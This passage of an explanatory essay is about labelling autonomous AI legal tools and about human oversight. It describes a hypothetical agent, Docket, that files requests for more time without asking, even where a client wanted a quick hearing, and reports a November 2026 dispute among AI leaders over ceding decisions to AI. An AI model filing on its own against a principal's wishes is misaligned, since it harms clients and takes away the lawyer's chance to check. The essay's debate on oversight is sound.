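A lawyer who bought the "drafting tool" might discover that it had asked the court for more time in a case where the client wanted a quick hearing. If the lawyer had bought the "autonomous agent" instead, they might approve its briefs without reading them. A firm that filed 100 of these briefs a year would file about nine with a serious mistake.

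The third label is the most informative, but it depends on what the company considers consequential. The company treats a request for more time as routine, but a client who wanted a quick hearing would disagree. The label also omits that, under a rule like the one in the Delaware case, the lawyer would be responsible for any filing under their signature, including a request that Docket filed overnight.

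A longer description could answer all three questions: "Docket files requests for more time without asking, and files briefs after you approve them. In our tests, 0.4% of the requests and 9% of the briefs contained a serious mistake, so read every case that a brief cites. You are responsible for everything Docket files." This is short enough for a launch page, though a seller might not want to print the 9% figure. The last sentence may be accurate but unfair, because a lawyer can't check a request before Docket files it. The company could reasonably turn off automatic filing by default or offer to cover the losses it causes.

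### The dispute between company leaders in November 2026

In November 2026, AI company leaders argued publicly about whether people should ever hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, a much larger version of this question. On November 25, Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand over this power, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about giving AI life-critical decisions. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke in favour of keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

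Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favours surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

The distinction is sensible. Someone in a self-driving car hands over thousands of small decisions about steering and braking but still chooses the destination, and elected governments still make the traffic laws. The distinction also shows why "keeping humans in charge" is too vague to guide product design. All three companies have agents that act for their users, so each has decided that people needn't make every choice themselves.

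Some tasks amount to making policy when one system does enough of them. Suppose a welfare office uses an agent to decide claims, and the law is unclear about whether a student who lives with their parents counts as a separate household. Human caseworkers would probably disagree, and the disagreement might reach a manager or a court. An agent that answered the same way in 100,000 cases would in effect be setting the policy. Checking a sample of decisions might not reveal this, because each could be a reasonable reading of the law. Someone with the authority to set the policy would have to decide, before the agent started, how it should read the rule.
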